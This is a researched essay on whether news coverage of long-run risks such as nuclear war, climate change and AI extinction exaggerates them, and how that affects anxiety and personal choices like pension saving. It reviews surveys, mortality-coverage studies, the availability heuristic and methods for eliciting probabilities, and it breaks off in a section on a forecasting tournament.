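# Media Coverage of Long-Run Risks, Anxiety and Personal Decisions: The Evidence and How It Is Measured

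## The claim, its four premises and the words it uses

A long-run risk is a possible catastrophe that is years or decades away, or that has no precedent, so its probability cannot be established from past cases. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe climate change and loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these are also existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most people know about these dangers mainly through the media. A common complaint is that the coverage makes the dangers look bigger than they are, that this makes people anxious, and that anxious people make worse decisions about children, money, study and work.

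Public alarm has come in three waves since 1980, over nuclear war, climate change and AI. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* cites Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans in late 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. That share fell to 29% by 1989. Alarm about climate change grew from the late 2010s. In *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal classed 26% of Americans as "Alarmed", up from 15% ten years earlier. Alarm about AI followed in 2023, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life rose from 38% to 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

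The complaint has come back with each wave. A recent version is an opinion piece by Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, who fear that people will become so absorbed in what might go wrong with AI that they stop noticing what is going right. Laid out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Coverage presents long-run risks as larger or more certain than the evidence warrants.
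2. Coverage raises people's perceived probability of catastrophe, their worry or their anxiety.
3. These beliefs and feelings change personal decisions.
4. The changed decisions are worse by the person's own goals.

If all four premises hold, coverage produces distorted decisions. A decision is distorted if it serves the person's own goals less well than the one they would make with well-founded beliefs and proportionate feelings. Because the standard is the person's own goals, someone who thinks everybody ought to have children or a pension cannot count every news reader without them as harmed by the coverage.

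### One reader, and four places where the argument can break

A 30-year-old who pays into a workplace pension might read that AI may kill everyone within ten years and stop paying in. Such warnings were easy to find in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covered the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. His post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Tobes reported a similar pension decision across a whole workplace in a forum post titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*.

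If the saver's news overstated the danger, the exaggeration could have come from the journalism or from the expert opinion it reported, and checking each requires different evidence. A reporter who writes that Hubinger put the odds above 10% has reported Hubinger correctly, even if little evidence supports the figure. Coverage can also report an estimate accurately but misstate how certain it is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of AI catastrophe that run from 10%–25% (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) to 99.99% (the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave 10%–20% and told CNN that anybody who offers such numbers is "just making a wild guess". If the saver remembers Hinton's estimate but forgets that he called such numbers guesses, she will be more certain of it than he was.

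Even if the coverage were completely fair, she could still become frightened, stop paying and regret it at 65. The premise about exaggeration would then be false and the other three true, and a newspaper could protect her only by making its reporting less accurate. On climate change, more Americans think the news generally underestimates the seriousness of global warming (44%) than think it exaggerates it (32%), according to a 2026 Gallup poll. The poll measured opinions about the coverage, not its accuracy.

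Coverage may not be the source of a person's belief or feeling, though the link looks obvious in single cases. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described Molly Kinder, a mother of three who already studied AI's effects on jobs. She came across the extinction warnings on social media just after dropping her children at school, and stopped dead a block from the door. The pension saver, however, might have got her fear from colleagues and read the news only afterwards. In that case, even if the news exaggerates, her fear drives her decision and the decision hurts her, the coverage is not to blame.

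Whole populations do not simply follow the coverage either. Between 2023 and 2026 the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The two groups read and watch different things, so this does not refute the premise, but it does count against any uniform effect of "the media". Timing is awkward for the premise as well. By March 2026, in the judgement of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), public talk of AI catastrophe had largely died away. Yet Pew's measure of concern stayed between 50% and 52% in every year from 2023 to 2026. (Pew asks about AI in daily life, where job losses may weigh more than extinction, so the comparison is loose.)

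Strong feelings can also leave a decision unchanged. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor described seeking counselling after coming to expect advanced AI about 20 years sooner than before. They likened the experience to a terminal diagnosis, and antidepressants helped. They were still saving for retirement, though they were also spending more freely and moving into a career in AI. The third premise therefore held for this person's career but not for their retirement saving. When the third premise fails completely, the fourth can be true only as a conditional, for example that a saver who kept paying in would have been wrong to stop.

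Stopping pension contributions also doesn't prove that a person acted out of fear. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that Musk predicted AI will create so much abundance that retirement savings won't matter. A saver who believed him would stop contributing out of hope, and a researcher who looked only at pension contributions could not tell that saver from a frightened one.

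The remaining question is whether the decision was bad. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reported that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, then in his late 20s, was putting no money into his 401(k), the standard American workplace pension. Hendrycks thought the probability of catastrophe over a longer horizon was substantial and wanted to be able to reach the money if a disaster came. Keeping savings liquid is at least a coherent plan given that belief and goal, but it may still be a poor one if the belief is wrong or the tax advantages are large. For the 30-year-old, the answer depends on how likely the catastrophe is in each year, what her employer would have contributed, and what she does with the money instead.

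### Hazard, risk, worry and anxiety

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and a risk is the chance of that harm combined with its severity. A nuclear arsenal is always a hazard, but the risk from it rises and falls with the political situation. Headlines often include the hazard but leave out the risk. For example, the word "could" in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) is compatible with a probability of one in two or one in a million.

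The similar-sounding term "hazard rate" describes the risk itself. It is the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, is a hazard rate of about 1% a year, because 0.99 to the tenth power is roughly 0.90.

Risk perception is what a person believes and feels about a danger, as opposed to the danger's actual size. The beliefs include perceived probability, the chance a person gives when asked. Among the feelings, worry is repeated thought about a possible bad outcome. Our saver might worry about extinction on most of her train journeys. Fear is a response to a threat that seems definite and close, and she might feel it as a pounding heart while reading the resignation post. Anxiety is an unpleasant state of alertness to an uncertain threat, and it might leave her tense for weeks about something that may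 never come. Psychologists also use the term dread for the feeling attached to a hazard that people see as catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable.

Ordinary anxiety is not an illness, though it can interfere with daily life. A clinical anxiety disorder has to meet stricter criteria. For generalised anxiety disorder, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual requires excessive anxiety and hard-to-control worry about several areas of life, on more days than not for at least six months. It also requires accompanying symptoms, such as poor sleep or muscle tension, and marked distress or impairment. Someone who has slept badly for only a month because of worry about AI would not meet these criteria.

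The best evidence that people can believe a disaster is fairly likely without worrying much about it comes from research on nuclear war. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of American adults. Respondents in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and respondents in Chicago put it at one in two. Most Americans did not expect to survive one. From these two beliefs, Fiske concluded that people were in effect giving themselves about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack. A cancer patient with those odds would be badly upset. Yet the typical adult reported fear only when asked, seldom thought about nuclear war otherwise, and did nothing about it. Survivalists, who stocked shelters, rated nuclear war as relatively likely but did not report being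 worried.

The same gap appears with AI. A man named Liu, interviewed in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (The Public's Radio), put the chance of AI doom at around 50%. He said he was smiling "because there's nothing we can do about it."

This makes many headline figures hard to interpret. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 60% might both reasonably answer "very concerned", and either may feel little anxiety. People also voice concern about many things at once. When YouGov asked in 2023, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, but AI ranked only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. The answer options also affect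 the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and noted that many people choose a middle answer when they can, though every survey had more Americans negative about AI than positive.

Surveys that use stronger words, such as "fear", have the same problem. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) covers a survey in which fear of AI outranked fear of loved ones dying. That ranking probably does not reflect what people would feel if each thing happened, or even what keeps them awake. Reports from therapists come closer to measuring felt distress. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) cites a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly hears clients' fears about AI. But people in therapy are not representative of the public, and a worry raised in a session is not a diagnosis.

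### Why long-run risks are a special case

A researcher can ask people how many die in road accidents each year and check their answers against the recorded number. There is no such number for extinction by AI or a full-scale nuclear war. For climate change, scientists have temperature records, physical models and estimates of deaths from heat, but nothing comparable for a collapse of civilisation. Where there is no death toll, "exaggerated" can only mean exaggerated relative to arguments, models or expert opinion, and experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ at least severalfold.

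Experience won't correct the saver's beliefs much either. Suppose she thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe in a decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. If those ten years pass without one, Bayes' rule implies that her confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

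These risks are also unusual in how little one person can do about them. Worry about a road accident can make someone fasten a seat belt, but most readers of Coxon's warning have no equivalent precaution. Forlini complained that the warning left open what people are supposed to do about it. Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed from other Americans chiefly in how often they thought about nuclear war and in believing that citizens could help prevent it. People without that belief may stay calm, as Liu does, or they may act on what they do control, such as their pension contributions, although stopping those doesn't change the probability of extinction.

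### What each kind of study can show about cause

Three of the four premises involve cause or comparison, and the common research designs differ in how far they can support them. A cross-sectional survey questions many people once, so it can show whether fear and saving are correlated. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people more fearful of nuclear war were less likely to be savers. Such a survey cannot by itself show whether fear affected saving, saving affected fear, or something else, such as insecure work, affected both. A panel study questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether the fear came before the change in saving, but a job loss between two rounds could still cause both. A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to see different material, such as an article on AI extinction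 or one on AI in farming, and compares their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the material, though the experiment usually measures only what people say they would do minutes after reading one article. A natural experiment uses an event outside the researcher's control that changed exposure, such as a broadcast that reached one region but not its neighbour. It can show effects on actual behaviour over months or years, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

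Many studies fall short of all four designs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The shift among newcomers is probably real, and the event is its most likely cause. But the audience chose to come, no comparison group heard a different talk, and the second survey was taken too soon after the event to show whether the new estimates lasted.

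A comparison group can mislead too. In November 1983, American television showed *The Day After*, a film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Both viewers and people who had not watched it thought more about nuclear war afterwards, apparently because its publicity reached both groups. A researcher who only compared the two groups after the broadcast could have concluded that neither had changed.

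## How the news selects and amplifies catastrophes

The claim that news coverage exaggerates danger is easiest to test for ordinary causes of death, because official statistics record how many people die of each.

### Coverage compared with deaths

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) counted the articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website that mentioned each of 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths and got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed only 16 people in the country that year. The three outlets barely differed, despite their different politics. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times.

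Those multiples are too high. The search terms for homicide included "assault", "shooting" and "violent crime" (Acisu, 2025), so an article about a shooting that killed nobody could count. Articles on terrorism in foreign conflicts also counted, while the death figures covered only the United States. Much of the 18,000 probably reflects the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. The shortage of articles on heart disease is harder to attribute to the method, because its search terms were also broad and included high blood pressure. A repeat of the analysis on more than 200 American news sources gave similar shares.

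A longer series shows the same skew. Isch's *Death in the news* compared 14 risks from 1999 to 2020. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* puts the number of articles it used at 823,406. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Isch also found that changes in the number of deaths from a risk accounted for only about 2% of the changes in its coverage, so the number of stories was almost no guide to whether deaths were rising or falling.

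The imbalance is at least half a century old. *Charting Death* quotes a 1979 newspaper study in which Combs and Slovic found about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases combined, even though disease killed roughly 90 times as many Americans as homicide did at the time.

None of this proves that any single article was wrong. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and a newspaper that covered deaths in proportion would have to repeat much the same story daily. Our World in Data does not call for coverage to match deaths exactly. Murders also have culprits, and the public has reasons to follow a case that are unrelated to the murder rate. The counts establish that newsrooms select dramatic deaths, but they support the premise about exaggeration only if readers judge the size of a danger by the number of stories about it.

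### The availability heuristic

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. It usually works, since common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable. Someone who reads ten reports of murders for every report of a suicide will recall murders more easily, and may conclude that murder is more common.

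*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested how well people judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. The researchers gave 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes and asked which killed more Americans, and by how much. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose it, and on average they estimated that accidents were 25 times as common a cause of death. The students also ranked tornadoes above asthma, which killed 20 times as many people.

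In a further experiment, other participants estimated how many people died from each cause per year. They greatly overestimated deaths from rare causes and greatly underestimated deaths from common ones. Botulism killed about two Americans a year, but the average estimates in two groups were 88 and 379. Heart disease killed 738,000, but neither group's average reached 26,000. This pattern affects undramatic causes as much as dramatic ones, so it isn't evidence of media influence. But participants also overestimated floods, tornadoes, accidents and cancer relative to other causes of similar frequency, and underestimated diabetes, asthma and tuberculosis.

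To see whether news could explain this second pattern, the researchers went through 184 days of the local paper in Eugene, Oregon. The paper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. The more deaths it reported from a cause, the more people tended to overestimate how common such deaths were, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 in the two groups. Participants' estimates did not improve when the researchers explained the biases and asked people to avoid them.

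The finding became a textbook standard, but it has replicated poorly. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched for later studies that had measured both coverage and judgements for most of these causes and found two, one German and one Swiss. The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three data sets, but people overestimated them only in the original. The combined data were about seven times more likely if drama made no difference to people's errors than if it did. The number of deaths people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their judgements. Pachur's explanation is that people remember the murder reports well but discount them because they know that news is a poor sample.

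The three samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and Pachur compared only how people ranked the causes, so someone who ranked murder correctly but thought it was twice as common as it is would look unbiased. Even so, the claim that skewed coverage skews people's beliefs is much less secure than its fame suggests.

It may hold up better for long-run risks, however. If people correct the news by thinking of deaths in their own circle, they can do so for heart attacks but not for AI catastrophe, because nobody knows a victim. They might then rely on the news because they have nothing else to go on, or they might just as easily discount it as before and have no firm view. We can't tell which from Pachur's data, because all 41 causes had yearly statistics.

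### Whether negative headlines win readers

A common commercial explanation for the skew is that bad news attracts readers, so newsrooms supply it. The best-known test uses data from Upworthy, a website that ran experiments in which it randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and compared the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering more than 205 million headline views, in *Negativity drives online news consumption*.

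In Upworthy's headline experiments, an average of 1.39% of views led to a click. In a headline of about 15 words, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise a click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks per 10,000 views. Differences between whole headlines could be much larger. For one story, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work drew clicks from 0.92% of views, and one that appealed to their support for the troops drew 0.21%. Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so other features that negative headlines share might explain some of the effect.

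The result for fear is the most relevant to extinction stories, and it counts against the commercial explanation. Fear words slightly reduced clicks, though Robertson and colleagues had predicted they would increase them. Sadness words increased clicks, and anger words made no clear difference.

The overall finding held up in two checks on the same archive. Matias (2024), who had helped to publish the archive, reported that 22% of the tests may not have been properly randomized, probably because of a fault in how the site stored pages. Robertson and colleagues left those tests out and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp, in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original numbers. When they used language models to rate the tone of the headlines, they still found that negative headlines got more clicks, but no longer found that positive ones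 got fewer.

But Upworthy was a single, rather unusual site, and other news sites do not follow its pattern. The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* reports that negative wording had no average effect across more than 150,000 headline experiments at 398 news platforms, although the effect varied widely between platforms. In follow-up experiments, readers who wanted credible information took negative language as a sign of manipulation and lost interest, whereas it could attract readers who wanted to be entertained. If so, an apocalyptic headline might draw readers to a tabloid but put them off a science magazine.

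Sharing follows a different pattern from clicking. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) covers 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites and finds that social media users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to the negative ones. The study was observational, so the difference may simply reflect negative articles reporting bigger events. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may have more influence on public acts such as sharing than on private ones such as clicking. If so, alarming stories could spread widely without being the ones most people choose to read.

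The evidence on AI catastrophe itself is mostly anecdotal. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a *Guardian* journalist, Steve Rose, who said that his paper's article on worst-case AI scenarios had five times as many readers as its article on the best case. The gap suggests that doom attracts readers, but the worst-case article's headline included a quotation about everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second, and the comparison can't separate the appeal of doom from the appeal of that headline.

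### Social amplification

Dangers become prominent through more than clicks and headlines. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried to explain why the public sometimes reacts very strongly to hazards that experts consider minor, but hardly at all to others that experts consider serious. Social amplification is their term for the process by which media, groups and institutions strengthen or weaken the response to a hazard.

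The process starts with a signal, which is information about the hazard, such as an accident or a scientific report. Relay stations, such as scientists, agencies, reporters, campaign groups and friends, pass the signal on, but drop some details and emphasize others. People then interpret what they hear, asking who is to blame, whether the authorities are competent, and whether the event is a freak event or a warning of worse to come. Their reactions produce secondary effects, such as lost sales, new regulations or lawsuits, which generate new signals and can spread to firms and places unconnected to the original event.

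The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 shows each step. The signal was a cooling failure that melted part of a reactor core but released little radiation and killed nobody. The plant's owner, federal regulators and the state governor gave conflicting accounts, and reporters relayed fears that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, but well over 100,000 people left. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened 12 days earlier and gave audiences a ready interpretation, that the operators didn't understand the reactor or tell the truth about it. The secondary effects included tighter regulation of the whole industry and a shutdown of the plant's undamaged second reactor that lasted until 1985.

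Critics object that no outcome could count against the social amplification framework, because it can explain a strong public reaction afterwards by saying that the stations amplified the signal, and a weak one by saying that they weakened it. American utilities, for example, had been cancelling reactor orders for several years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the industry's later decline fits social amplification but also fits rising costs and falling demand.

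The framework's defenders reply that it was never meant as a predictive theory. The 1988 paper presented it as a conceptual framework, and they value it for connecting work in psychology, media research and economics that would otherwise stay separate. They also point to tests of particular links. In 1992, Renn and colleagues compared 128 hazard events and found that the number of people exposed to a hazard affected public perception more than the number of dead and injured, while press coverage rose roughly in line with physical damage. The finding on coverage seems to conflict with the idea that the press is indifferent to harm, but the two may be compatible, because a bigger accident gets more coverage than a smaller one even though accidents as a class get more than strokes.

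The reply seems fair but limited, since it includes an admission that the framework cannot forecast which hazards will be amplified. The framework also has a problem with long-run risks. To show that the media amplified Three Mile Island, one needs a separate measure of how serious the accident was, and the radiation measurements provide it. Social media users certainly amplified Jacob Coxon's resignation post, but without a similar measure of the risk, nobody can say whether they also made it look bigger than it is.

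### Benchmarks for a risk with no past cases

Suppose a newspaper runs a front-page story every month about the risk of human extinction from AI. A critic who calls this too much needs some idea of how much coverage would be right.

One candidate is expected deaths, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. At Evan Hubinger's 10% within a decade, or about 1% a year, the United States, with roughly 340 million people, has 3.4 million expected deaths a year from AI, more than the 3.1 million who actually died of all causes in 2023. By this standard the monthly front page is absurdly little. At 0.1% per decade the figure falls to 34,000 a year, which is still more than homicide. At one in a million per decade it is 34, about twice the 2023 toll from terrorism. The arithmetic is the same each time, so the benchmark only passes the disagreement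 about probability on to the editor. (It also leaves out the generations who would never be born, which some people regard as most of what extinction would cost.)

A more modest standard is to compare coverage with expert estimates. Coverage meets this standard if readers come away with roughly what the experts believe, including how far they disagree. The comparison can reveal bias even when every quotation is accurate. The lowest estimate Axios collected was 10%, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who considers the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". A list without anyone like Mitchell understates the range of expert opinion, whoever turns out to be right. Choosing the experts is difficult, however, because estimates differ enormously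 between groups of them.

Other critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and find its causal claims poorly supported. In one version, talk of extinction feeds hype and draws money into AI. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. The argument also depends on attention being more or less fixed, but a reader drawn in by an extinction story might go on to read about biased hiring software.

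Different benchmarks can easily lead to opposite conclusions about the same front page. Its coverage of AI risk could be far too little by expected deaths if the risk is 10%, about right by expert opinion if the stories report the full range of views, and too much by share of attention if the paper never covers present harms. Someone who says that the media exaggerate AI risk without naming a benchmark is mostly saying that they think the risk is low.

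Content analyses of particular statements avoid this problem, because researchers code what each article asserts and compare it with an outside standard. Climate change suits this method because there is a strong scientific consensus that human activity is warming the planet. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles published by four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal weight to human and natural causes, so the typical article made the science look less certain than it was. McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 articles from five countries, published between 2005 and 2019, and judged about 90% of them accurate on this point. Both studies therefore contradict the premise that the news exaggerates, at least on the causes of warming. Neither tested whether articles overstate how bad the consequences will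 be, which is what people who complain of climate alarmism usually mean.

The evidence on AI coverage is more limited. Freethink cites an analysis of British coverage from early 2023 in which only 13% of headlines concerned positive uses of AI. But the other 87% would include headlines about students cheating with ChatGPT as well as those about extinction, so the figure is a poor measure of how much coverage concerned catastrophe. The analysis also covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release.

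### The case that unprecedented catastrophes get too little attention

Availability may also lead people to underestimate some risks. In a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that people underrate extinction because they have never seen one. His main evidence was that people on flood plains tended to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen, and that many refused flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite related surveys, in which people judged natural hazards more accurately the more recently a major one had struck. If people prepare only for disasters as bad as those they remember, they may completely overlook a kind of disaster that has no smaller versions.

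In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), law professor Jonathan Wiener argued that public alarm is strongest for unusual events that people can picture from recent experience, and weak both for common causes of death and for catastrophes too rare for anyone to remember. He attributed the neglect of these rare catastrophes to the lack of memories, to numbing, where concern fails to grow with the number of victims, and to weak deterrence, since there might be no courts left to punish whoever caused a global catastrophe. Societies mostly learn to regulate dangers after a disaster, which would be too late for catastrophes of this kind.

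Wiener's version fits the mortality studies well. Terrorism is rare but familiar, and it gets enormous coverage. Newsrooms need an event to report, and for extinction they have only warnings, reports and resignations. The news might therefore give too much coverage to dramatic dangers in general but too little to the most extreme ones.

The assumption that nothing comes to mind is weak. Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic covers imagined examples as well as remembered ones, and films have supplied plenty of imagined examples of both nuclear war and hostile machines. Benj Edwards, a technology reporter whom Freethink interviewed, thinks that a lifetime of science fiction has primed people to expect AI to take over. The heuristic alone doesn't predict whether people will overrate AI catastrophe or underrate it, because that depends on whether imagined examples influence them as remembered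 ones do or much less.

Surveys suggest that people do have these dangers in mind when asked about them. The concerned majority in Quinnipiac's poll and the high odds people gave nuclear war in Fiske's review are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that people underrate unprecedented disasters. But Fiske also found a lack of everyday worry, which is close to what Wiener means by numbing.

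## Measuring risk perception as a probability

To tell whether people overrate or underrate the risk of a catastrophe, researchers need to know how likely people think it is. They can learn this only by asking people or watching what they do. Asking is much cheaper, so nearly all the evidence comes from surveys. The answers depend heavily on the elicitation format, which is how a survey asks for the probability. In one case, the same pool of people gave a median chance of human extinction of 1 in 20 in one format and 1 in 15 million in another.

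### What a probability question needs

People can only put a probability on an event if they know what would count as the event. Before a 2005 meeting about bird flu, researchers asked the experts due to attend how likely the H5N1 virus was to become "an efficient human-to-human transmitter" in the next three years. They defined "efficient" as able to pass through at least two generations of human infections, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*. Polls about AI usually define the event less precisely. Someone asked whether AI "will destroy humanity" must guess whether the question covers the next decade or the next thousand years, and whether humanity would count as destroyed if a few thousand people survived.

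Respondents also need to know how the scale works. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI could have experiences, defined 50% in its instructions as meaning that an event is as likely to happen as not, and 0% as meaning that it will certainly never happen. The definition of 0% matters for remote risks. A person who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance should not answer 0%, but if she rounds up to 1%, she overstates her belief by a factor of 10,000.

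Researchers usually summarise the answers with the median, the middle answer when all are ranked. A few answers of 100% affect the median less than the average, but the median can still be misleading when many people use the scale in a way the researchers did not intend.

### Verbal scales

Many polls offer choices such as "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not very likely" instead of asking for numbers. These questions are easy to answer, but people attach different numbers to the same phrase, and the number can also depend on how bad the outcome is. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people on a scheme that ties each phrase to a range of probabilities. When people saw numbers, alone or next to the words, their understanding matched the scheme better and they distinguished low probabilities from high ones better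 than when they saw only words. The experiment tested how people read probabilities rather than how they report their own, but a pollster interpreting the answer "somewhat likely" faces much the same problem.

People can describe a risk in the same words but assign it very different probabilities. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict rare events. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan described herself as an optimist and, in Karger's paraphrase, answered "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." On a verbal scale, she might well have chosen "not very likely", the same answer as people who would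 have said one in a million.

### The surplus of "50%" answers

Percentages avoid that problem, but when researchers ask people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, a suspiciously large number answer 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this to the open-ended format, in which respondents write in any number they like. Some people seem to write 50 because they are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea. The excess 50s disappeared when the researchers offered a scale with explicit response options.

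Economists who study expectations have the same difficulty. According to *What can we learn from the fifties?*, the excess of 50% answers in their surveys has particularly embarrassed researchers, because some of those answers probably carry no information. Two imperfect remedies exist. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, worked on redistributing the excess to other parts of the scale, which requires an assumption about what those people would have said. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. An analyst can then set the "don't knows" aside, but learns nothing about what those people believe.

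The surplus of 50% answers probably distorts results more for long-run risks than for cancer. Having no idea is a reasonable reaction to a question about extinction, so more people may answer 50% for that reason. If most of the other answers are small, each misplaced 50% also pushes the result upwards. Suppose that of 100 respondents, 45 say 1%, 15 say 10%, and 40 say 50% because they have no idea. The median is 10%, but it would be 1% without those 40.

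This also affects Gallup's polls on world war from the 1980s, which counted everyone who put the chance at 50% or higher. People with no idea would answer 50% and be counted, so the 52% in 1983 may include many who had no firm expectation of war. The fall by 1989 is easier to trust, provided that Gallup asked the same way each time, because "no idea" answers would then have inflated both figures.

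### Odds and frequencies

Very small percentages need awkward decimals, so "1 in 100,000" is easier to read than "0.001%". For this reason, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1%. But the format also affects how large a chance seems. People generally find "1 in 20" more threatening than "5%". They also judge an event more likely at 10 in 200 than at 1 in 20, apparently because ten cases seem like more than one. Denes-Raj and colleagues reproduced this result in three experiments.

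The "1 in X" form can also confuse people because a larger X means a smaller risk, so someone who wants to express more worry has to write a smaller number. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against asking people to compare such chances when X differs.

Even specialists find frequencies hard to use when an event is rare. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities about oesophageal cancer from medical experts in the Netherlands. When the experts marked their answers on a line from 0 to 1, they seemed to space the marks to look neat. When they were asked instead to picture 100 patients with particular characteristics, they found it very difficult or impossible because the disease is so uncommon there. To picture a 1-in-30-million chance of extinction this century, a person would have to imagine 30 million versions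 of the century, with extinction in only one of them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest test of these problems for the risk of extinction itself, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change and biological risks exchanged forecasts and arguments with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events in the short term. The institute paid prizes for useful arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI, and that neither side changed the other's mind much.

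The institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates on the same risks. The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of events with known probabilities and then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

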